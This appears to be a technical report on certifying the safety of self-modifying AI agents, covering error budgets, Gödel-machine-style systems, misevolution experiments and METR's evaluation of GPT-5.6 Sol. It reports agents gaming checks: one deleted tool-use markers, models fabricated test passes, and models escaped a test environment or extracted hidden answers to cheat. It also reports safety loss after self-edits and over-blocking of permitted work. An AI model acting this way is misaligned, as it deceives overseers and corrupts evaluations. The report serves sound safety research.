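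Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, which lets the evaluator stop early. When the capability is absent, it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. For example, the evaluator could keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by about 1.009 whenever the model fails at the dangerous task, and divide it by 10 whenever the model succeeds. These factors compare how likely each outcome is at a success rate of 0.1% and at a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter how many trials are run, so the evaluator can check it after every trial and stop when it reaches 20. If the model never succeeds, this takes 332 trials, compared with 473 for the fixed test that tolerates one success. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator can continue testing and needs 587 trials in total, provided there are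 no more successes.

Adding trials to an ordinary fixed test after a bad result is not valid in the same way, because it gives an unsafe model extra chances to pass.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may well lack the capability, but a model that fails a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a success rate of 14%, so a claim that the rate is below 1% remains undetermined. Statistical testing is also uncommon in the wider field. Only 16% of the more than 440 AI safety benchmarks in a review reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, used statistical methods to compare models.

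Some evaluators include an undetermined result in their rules. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI that supports medical decisions, can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". The verdict is "inconclusive" when the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, contains the threshold.

### Sharing an error allowance between versions

A 5% chance of wrongly clearing one version is often acceptable, but a self-modifying system may need clearance many times. If a developer submits 20 versions in a row, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and the assessor runs 299 new trials on each, the chance that at least one version passes every trial is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found the same effect in 20,000 simulated studies that each compared two groups of pupils on 20 outcomes. When the groups did not really differ, 64.4% of the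 studies still wrongly found at least one difference.

The standard remedy is to divide the allowance. With 5% to spend on 20 versions, each gets 0.25%, and the number of clean trials needed per version is

ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 = 596.1,

which rounds up to 597. This doubles the work for each version, from 299 trials, and brings the total to 11,940. The chance of wrongly clearing any of the 20 is then at most 5%. In the simulated studies this method, the Bonferroni correction, cut the share with a false finding to 4.7%.

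The Bonferroni correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs can't exceed the sum of their chances. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that Zbyněk Šidák's slightly more lenient threshold is valid if the tests are known to be independent. In this example, it would save only three trials per version. If errors tend to occur together, as they might when each version closely resembles the last, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary.

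The allowance has to cover every version the assessor tests, including those that fail. Otherwise a developer could make trivial edits to a rejected version and resubmit it until one copy passed by chance.

If the modifications never end, a fixed share per version eventually uses up the 5% allowance. At 0.25% per version, this happens after 20 versions, and after 1,000 independently tested versions, all with a 1% failure rate, the chance of having cleared at least one is 92%. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within the allowance. For example, the kth version can get a share of 5% divided by k(k + 1). The first version then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%.

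| Version | Share of the 5% | Clean trials needed for a 1% bound | Chance that a version with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 368 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 766 | 46% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 30% |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 1,673 | 19% |

The number of trials grows slowly from one version to the next. But because later versions have to pass longer tests, the assessor will reject more and more good ones unless the tests also allow a few failures, and allowing failures requires even more trials.

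A developer can avoid dividing an error allowance into ever smaller shares by making a weaker promise, such as at most a 5% chance of a mistake in each calendar year. The chance of at least one mistake over ten independent years could then be as high as 40%. Some developers make no claim about the future. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes re-running a set of checks at every release and acknowledges that this does not prove the system can never fail them as it grows.

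### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improving system that accepts a modification given a statistical certificate that the new version scores higher on average than the old one, rather than the proof of usefulness that the original Gödel machine requires. The new system's error budget keeps the total chance of ever accepting an update that does not improve the average score below a chosen level, such as 5%.

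The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data. It then freezes one candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the method of choosing test cases. The gate reserves a share of the error budget before any new results come in. Both versions then attempt the same freshly drawn test cases. If the evidence meets the threshold set by the reserved share, the candidate replaces the current version; otherwise the current version stays. The share is used up either way, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is in place.

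One certificate works like a series of bets. The score starts at 1, and the gate bets a fixed fraction of it, say a fifth, on each paired comparison. The score then grows by 20% if only the candidate gets the answer right, shrinks by 20% if only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better on average, the score is not expected to grow, so it has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. The first update has a 2.5% share of the budget, so its score must reach 40, which takes 21 wins if there are no losses. The tenth update has a smaller share, so its score must reach 2,200.

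Wu and colleagues prove that the total chance of a mistake stays within the budget, even if each proposal depends on everything that happened before. The candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. The guarantee covers only the average score, so an update could raise that score and still introduce a rare, disastrous failure.

In their first experiment, the system adjusted the settings of a program that calculates integrals. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes, and the exact effect of each change was known. A gate using a quick screen of eight comparisons accepted at least one harmful update in 76.5% of the sequences. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none in any sequence, which by the usual approximation puts its error rate per sequence below about 0.15%. Its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick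 screen, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% chance of error on each test with no limit on the total across tests, also accepted no harmful updates and did slightly better with fewer comparisons. When the accuracy requirement was stricter, even the quick screen accepted no harmful updates.

The budget made more difference in simulations that included many useless updates. The simpler gate accepted at least one non-improving update in 3.4% to 4.0% of sequences, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. However, almost all the mistakes the Statistical Gödel Machine avoided were updates that changed nothing, and it ended with a lower score in all four settings. When the best available improvements were small, it accepted about 0.3 useful updates per sequence, while the simpler gate accepted 1.3. It therefore looks like a poor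 choice for a developer who only wants to avoid harm. An assessor who has to vouch for every accepted update might still prefer it, because the simpler gate has no guarantee over a long sequence.

The third experiment used real training. It started from an image classifier and tried three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) in each round. In the first round, the selected candidate beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, and the gate accepted it. In the second round, the candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but of 25,000 new draws, only the candidate was right on 401 and only the parent on 405. The gate kept the parent. A later check on separate images put the rejected candidate 0.04 points ahead, so whether it was better than its parent is best treated as undetermined. Two decisions are little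 evidence of how the method performs over hundreds of updates.

The 2026 revision of the paper also reclassifies several earlier results. For example, the average gain on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 was positive, but the lower bounds in the original graphic were negative, so Wu and colleagues no longer count it as a certified improvement.

An average score can also hide losses on tasks the agent used to get right. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much each update to an agent's prompts, code and tools adds to the overall score through tasks the agent used to fail, and how much results change, in either direction, on tasks it used to get right. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, the update adds 5 points to the overall score through those tasks, and results on the other 80% change by at most 3 points on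 average. Even if all those changes are losses, the overall gain is at least 5 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 points, before subtracting an allowance for measurement error.

Because of this caution, the rule cannot validate improvements above a certain score, even though better versions may exist. For example, if an agent fails 5% of its tasks, the permitted change is still 3 points, and measurement error could account for 2 more, the rule cannot validate any improvement once the agent scores about 95 out of 100. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can validate improvements beyond the point where this one stops, though this may take more testing as the gains get smaller.

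### Why a fixed classifier accepts less and less

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can remain both safe and useful forever. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

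- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting good changes.

Without the second condition, a gate that rejects everything would qualify.

The argument concerns gates that classify each change by a few measured features. It assumes that any feature values found among safe changes also occur among unsafe ones. For example, suppose the gate gives each change a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts 9.2% of safe ones. If it accepts only one unsafe change in 10,000, it accepts 0.33% of safe ones.

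More generally, Scrivens shows that

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. In the bell-curve example, C = 2.72 and β = ⅔ are valid choices. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², then TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These terms add up to less than 10, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long it ran.

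The theorem covers only risk allowances that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that with a slower schedule, such as 1/(n(ln n)²), a classifier can in principle meet both conditions, so overlap alone does not make the conditions incompatible. A further result, which also covers these slower schedules, limits how many safe changes a classifier can accept on average in any finite run. In the bell-curve example, if the δₙ sum to 1, the gate can accept on average at most 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000, or 87 of a million.

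The proposed solution is a gate that accepts a change only when it can guarantee safety. Suppose a check has shown that a robot controller keeps the robot at least 10 cm from every obstacle. If changing the controller's weights shifts the robot's path by at most 50 cm per unit of change, then any change smaller than 0.2 is safe. The gate accepts every version within that distance of the checked one and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unsafe change in the situations the original check covered, and it can keep accepting changes forever.

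Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A version counted as unsafe if its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was at least double that of the starting version. All 50 versions sampled inside the permitted region were safe. Of 100 versions outside it, 92 were also safe, but the gate would have rejected them. The guarantee depends on a limit on how quickly perplexity can change, which Scrivens estimated from random probes. The 50 clean trials alone would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the share of unsafe versions inside the region. For systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers, Scrivens calculated the corresponding limit instead of estimating it.

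This depends on the information the gate uses, although the paper presents it as a fundamental difference between classifying and verifying. The distance from a checked version is also a measured feature, and the theorem would not apply to a classifier that used it either, because no unsafe change lies within the permitted distance. The second condition also counts accepted changes whether or not they help. A system that can never move far from its starting point may accept a million small changes and hardly improve. To go further, it needs somebody to check a new starting point.

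Another option is to collect more evidence for each decision. In the bell-curve example, the gate uses one noisy score per change. If it could average 100 independent scores, the centres would be ten standard deviations apart, and the gate could reject nearly all unsafe changes while accepting nearly all safe ones. This is why the number of trials in the table above rises with each version. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for their own method. If the strength of the evidence per update has a fixed cap and the error shares have a finite sum, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many updates, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when it will stop. More evidence helps only if the overlap comes from noise, so averaging more scores won't help if the score leaves out what makes a change unsafe.

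Scrivens lists further exceptions, including systems that can only choose changes from a region already known to be safe, and runs of 100 changes or fewer in which a classifier may be good enough. The theorem also counts δₙ as though every proposal were unsafe, so the real risk is smaller if unsafe proposals are rare or become rarer.

### Systems that can outgrow their tests

An agent that can save unlimited notes can pass any fixed set of tests by storing the answers. Each new note improves its score, but a perfect score on 300 questions whose answers it has stored is no reason to expect it to answer the 301st correctly. Wang and colleagues study when this can happen to self-modifying systems generally.

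The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a family of prediction rules. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules that split a number line at up to d points have a VC dimension of d + 1, because they can fit every pattern of answers for d + 1 examples but not for d + 2. If the system can keep adding split points, its capacity has no limit.

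The paper's main theorem concerns guarantees that hold whatever the data look like, as long as the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. Such a guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all rules the system could ever reach has bounded capacity. Keeping every version simple isn't enough, because a system that holds one fixed rule at a time has zero capacity at each step but might be able to reach every possible rule over its lifetime.

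Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a new version only if it stays within a family whose capacity is capped in advance and beats the old version on validation data by a margin large enough to cover sampling error. If every accepted update cuts the true error rate by at least one percentage point, a system that starts at 30% and cannot go below 10% will accept at most 20 updates.

Unlike an error budget, this guarantee does not weaken as the number of updates grows, because the sampling error covers every rule in the capped family at once. The developer can therefore reuse the same validation data for each update, provided nobody used those data to choose the cap or the margin. However, ignoring constants, a sampling error of one percentage point requires around 10,000 examples per unit of capacity, which means ten million for a capacity of 1,000 and trillions for a network with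 billions of weights.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often perform well on new data without meeting such worst-case conditions. Unlimited capacity therefore removes a guarantee but does not show that the system will do badly. Losing the guarantee matters most when the system chooses its own changes by looking at test results. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the point to safety training, arguing that a finite set of corrections may stop generalising if self-edits can expand capacity without limit. The gate itself also needs protection, because a capacity cap is ineffective if the system can relax it.

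### When the trials are not what the formula assumes

The 299-trial calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an assessor writes ten phrasings of each of 30 prompts. If the agent always treats the ten phrasings alike, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Trials can also be dependent if the agent remembers earlier ones, so assessors usually need to restore the same saved version of the agent before each trial. The Statistical Gödel Machine's budget allows successive updates to depend on one another, but the test within each update must still be valid.

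The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose an agent leaks data whenever an email has an encrypted attachment. If such emails make up one in 1,000 test cases but one in 20 real ones, the agent has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials and then fails on 5% of real emails. Safety training can cause a similar problem. X-Risk Daily's *AI safety mitigations can hide dangerous behaviour behind contextual triggers, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers found three common techniques can hide a model's bad behaviour in standard evaluations while still letting particular cues trigger it.

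An assessor who can estimate the mismatch can still give a bound. If 5% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the tests and the rest match, the agent could at worst fail all of the missing ones. A 1% bound on the failure rate in tests then becomes a bound of about 6% in use. Cai and colleagues similarly subtract any accumulated shift in users' tasks from the guaranteed gain from updates. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a claim about the whole family. For tests drawn from several environments, they find that the number needed depends on how far apart the environments are. If nobody knows what the missing tasks are or how common they are, the assessor cannot make such a correction, and the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

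The grader, whether a person or a program, can miss failures too. If a grader notices only one failure in ten, 299 trials with no recorded failures show only that the agent fails less than 10% of the time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this problem for tests of increasingly dangerous abilities. When the detection rate drops suddenly to 0.1 above a certain level of danger, the estimate of the AI's capabilities falls further below their true level as its hidden capabilities grow.

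Finally, the formula assumes that the agent would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. A model may recognise the test or interfere with it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, 299 clean trials still put its failure rate in tests below 1%, and 2,995 would put it below 0.1%, but neither result limits its failure rate in real use.

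## Experiments on agents that rewrite themselves

A statistical bound applies to one version or one update. Researchers have studied what happens to a property over many updates by letting agents modify themselves and testing them before, after and sometimes during the run. The best-known experiment of this kind was designed to make agents better at programming, and it provides little evidence about whether they stayed safe.

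### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires with a programming benchmark. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which lets a language model run commands and view or overwrite files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts the benchmark.

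A copy enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The score mainly affects how likely an agent is to become a parent later. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This lets the system recover from temporary drops in score, and the lineage of its best agent included two such drops.

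The agents could change their prompts, tools and workflow code, but not the model's weights or the rules for choosing parents. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved by the best agent had risen from 20% to 50%. SWE-bench is a benchmark of problems from real Python projects. The best agent had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

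On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, so almost a third of the gain disappeared. This often happens when the winner is chosen using a few noisy tests. The rest of the gain looks real, because an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, without any use of Polyglot, scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

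Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They did not report whether the evolved agents refused dangerous requests as often as the original agent did, so that property is undetermined. It is also undetermined for a later system of this type, because *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

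### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. For example, it reported that all tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect fabricated tool use, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent that avoided fabrication and used real tools throughout could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming tasks.

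Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker would find no markers even if the model was still inventing tool calls. Agent 96 reached 1.67 without disabling the check, in a line of agents that improved the logs and tried methods such as deleting fabricated tool calls from the output.

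The agents cheated this way even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from them, and the researchers saw more cheating when the code was not hidden. The score did not reveal the cheating, which is visible only in the code change. Even a perfect score earned without cheating would have been weak evidence, because three clean trials leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The researchers argue that three tasks are enough because a fault that appears in one is likely to appear in others.

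Moser and colleagues proved that a proxy score can rise while the true score falls, and this risk also applies to proxies meant to measure safety. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a perfect score that was an artefact. An agent's evolved workflow code appeared to complete all 30 programming tasks in its search set and block every attack on the results, while the original code had a combined score of 46.7% on the same tasks. The paper recommends judging security on tasks that the search has not used.

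*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to avoid the weaknesses of a fixed evaluator by letting the evaluators evolve too. A new evaluator has to pass a check against known correct answers before it can replace an old one, so the method still depends on some answers from outside the loop.

### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) set out to measure safety. They use "misevolution" to mean self-modification that leads to unintended harm, even without an attacker. They tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow separately. The table shows three of their comparisons, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* gives the figures for weights.

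| What changed | Amount of change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 rounds on a set of programming tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 20 rounds of optimisation | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Weights | Self-training on computer tasks | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

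*Weights.* The computer-use agent in the table stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Shao and colleagues also studied language models that invent coding problems and learn from solving them. All of these models became less safe, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps, the safety of two models with 7 billion weights declined gradually.

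*Memory.* The coding agent in the table used a much larger model, with 480 billion weights, which stayed fixed while the agent saved strategies from past tasks. After three rounds, the agent neither refused nor completed a quarter of the harmful requests. An assessor who counted only successful attacks would have seen a change of 20 percentage points and missed the 45-point fall in refusals. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

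Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60. According to its logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand that included memories of past successes. Models given these memories acted against the interests of users or businesses in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without them. Since the researchers wrote the memories, the result shows how much harm such memories can do, but not how often an agent would produce them.

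The optimiser produced a harmless-looking workflow that generated three answers and combined them. When a request was malicious, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which might be working malware rather than a simulation.

In one test, eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the pairs ended unsafely. In another test, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of software projects containing hidden malicious code. Neither test measured security before self-modification, so the results show that security was poor but not that self-modification made it worse. An agent that wrote a new program for every task might have done just as badly.

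### Forgetting after repeated self-edits

A self-modifying system can also lose ordinary knowledge. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material and updates its weights with it. For example, the model can read a passage, write notes and train on them so that it can later answer questions without the passage.

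The main experiments tested each edit separately. The researchers then applied a sequence of edits to the same model and kept retesting it on earlier tasks. Performance on those tasks gradually declined as edits accumulated, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Testing each edit only on its own task would have missed the decline, because an edit can succeed on that task while making the model worse at earlier ones.

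SEAL's training did not reward the model for retaining old knowledge, so the forgetting it showed is a baseline, and similar systems may forget less. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures the effect of each edit and rejects or scales down those that cause too much forgetting. SEAL's forgetting experiment did not test whether the model also stopped refusing requests it had previously refused. The loss of facts makes this plausible but does not establish it.

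### Permission checks that became unsafe

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether safety lasted over longer runs. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with small programs that correctly checked an agent's permission before each protected action. Language models then repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and each version had to pass a full set of tests to be accepted. The researchers separately recorded the programs' actions to detect both unauthorised actions and failures to do permitted work.

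A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and reusing it until the user's access token changes. After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a rule that allowed permission to be withdrawn elsewhere without changing the token. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they checked permission every time.

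The researchers also ran 48 longer histories, some using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. They introduced the new rule after eight rounds and continued to round 100. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept the same unsafe program to the end in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When it used fresh test results instead, none of the 48 chosen programs was unsafe on the main tests, but six acted without permission on separate tests with new combinations of events.

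Detecting a failure does not necessarily stop it either. Many systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. This situation arose 14 times in one comparison. Each time, keeping the current program left it unsafe, and returning to the original restored safety.

Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program instead of the failed code. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with one when the edits started from the original. Safe versions could still keep some of the savings. In a 12-round study, versions that had to pass full testing ended up fully correct and, on average, more than 43% cheaper to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

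### Memories of harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only an agent's memory. Agents completed harmless web or household tasks and saved what they learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks, with up to three relevant memories for each, and counted how often the agents complied.

Compliance rose in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three benchmarks. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks, with little guidance on when to refuse. In a similar experiment, GPT-4o complied with 51% of the browser tasks when it had memories, but only 38% when the researchers replaced them with general instructions of equal length, so longer prompts were probably not the cause.

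In other runs, the researchers added memories of the agent refusing harmful tasks. The memories limited the loss of safety, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often. A study that measured only safety would have missed this decline.

The longest run followed one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the increase was not random, but the evidence for this is weaker than their before-and-after comparisons. With 657 test cases, each measurement has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, and an unusually low first measurement would make all the later ones look worse. Reusing the same cases removes some of this noise, but there was only one run. It is undetermined whether safety keeps declining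 after the initial loss.

The permission experiment gives firmer evidence about causes, because its comparisons start from identical programs and use an exact record of what each program did. Zhao and colleagues cover more kinds of harm but rely on GPT-4o to judge the agents' behaviour. The permission failures appeared suddenly after an outside change, and fresh testing largely fixed them, whereas the memory effect appeared early, under unchanged conditions, and did not go away by itself. In both studies the model's weights stayed fixed, so neither shows what happens when the model doing the editing also changes.

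### An index of goal drift

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking drift with a single number, the Goal Drift Index. It combines changes in the meaning (weight 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12) of a system's output. The run stops if the index rises above a calibrated threshold of 0.44.

The test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which revised its work on 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas, but separate checks found 170 rule violations in the truthfulness tasks, 91 of them fabrications. An index below the threshold therefore doesn't show that a system is still truthful.

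One possible reason is how the index weights its components. If each component runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum, a complete change in meaning with no other change would score 0.38 and pass. A harmless change of format and style could raise the index without affecting the system's goals. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that stopped improving within the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%. It is better read as a proposal for monitoring than as evidence about how much self-modifying systems drift.

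*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) shows the same gap between words and behaviour. Key words describing the models' values survived extensive self-modification, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the models still acted on those values. In a run of 101 rounds, GPT-4o kept adopting changes it considered improvements, but a blinded judge could not tell the new version from the old at any of 20 sampled steps. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better.

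### Losses that only a chosen test could reveal

Most of the losses in these experiments would not have appeared in the scores the systems were trying to improve. The workflow optimiser was working on coding performance while refusals fell by 31 percentage points. Researchers found SEAL's forgetting only when they retested it on earlier tasks. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had also begun to refuse less often, their programming scores would not have shown it.

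*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models repeatedly trained on their own outputs became less safe over time, even though the initial outputs were harmless. According to the paper, standard tests of general ability may miss this decline. The decline did not appear when the researchers kept training on the same 20 safe answers from the original model, which suggests that the repeated loop, rather than training on those answers, was the cause.

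To attribute a loss to self-modification, researchers need a comparison with a system that did not modify itself. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built 48 sequences in which an agent could update itself during five ordinary assistant tasks and then faced five safety tests. A frozen copy took the same tests. The modified agents sometimes failed where the frozen copies did not, for example by giving out private information because of a habit learned in an earlier task.

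However, Das and colleagues chose tests that the frozen agent passed, then revised them to look for failures in the modified agent. This is a good way to find out whether self-modification can cause a failure, but it does not show how often it would do so in normal use. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how common drift is without an attacker. Measuring that would require a stream of ordinary updates and a set of safety tests fixed in advance.

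### Why a run without losses leaves longer runs undetermined

In Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, the agent became much less safe at round 60. If they had stopped after 50 rounds, they could have accurately reported that they observed no degradation, but anyone who used that result to predict the next ten rounds would have been wrong.

A short run without failures is weak evidence that a refusal will survive a long one. If each update had a 1% chance of removing the refusal, it would survive 80 updates about 45% of the time but 1,000 updates less than once in 20,000 attempts. Even if assessors tested perfectly after each of 80 consecutive updates and found the refusal intact every time, the upper bound on the risk per update would be 3.7%.

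Real runs usually provide less evidence than this. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, but its archive branched, so its best agent was the product of fewer than 80 successive modifications. The tests can also be too small to detect a loss. Shao and colleagues used ten queries at each check of the customer-service agent, and ten clean answers leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

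The calculation also assumes that the risk per update stays the same. An agent that gains new tools may become able to make more dangerous changes, while one that has reached a plateau may barely change. Gong and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both leave open whether safety properties survive longer sequences of updates. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that 800 steps may be far fewer than a deployed agent goes through.

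Assessors also cannot assume that results from small models apply to larger ones. In the permission experiment, testing only Qwen3 Coder at the first check would have suggested that the optimised programs were safe under the new rule, while testing only GPT-5.6 Sol would have suggested that almost none were. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better than some smaller models at repairing programs that had already failed. A more capable model can therefore be better at fixing one problem and more likely to introduce another.

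The optimised programs passed every test under the old rule and could have kept passing indefinitely, so a longer run would not have been enough to reveal the permission failures. The programs became unsafe when the rule changed, with no further change to their code.

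## Tests whose results cannot be interpreted

In the permission experiment, an exact record showed whether each program had acted without authorisation. Tests of the most capable models are often much harder to interpret. An evaluator may learn little from a well-planned test if the model cheated, the tasks were too easy to show how capable it is, or the model suspected it was being tested and behaved differently.

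In June 2026, the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, found serious cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model.

### What a time horizon measures

METR sums up a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long skilled people take to do the task. It does not mean how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

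To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a suite of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time people need, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the success rate is 50%. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

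When a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a model with a long horizon still fails many short tasks. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### One data set, three horizons

METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

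METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Beyond 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

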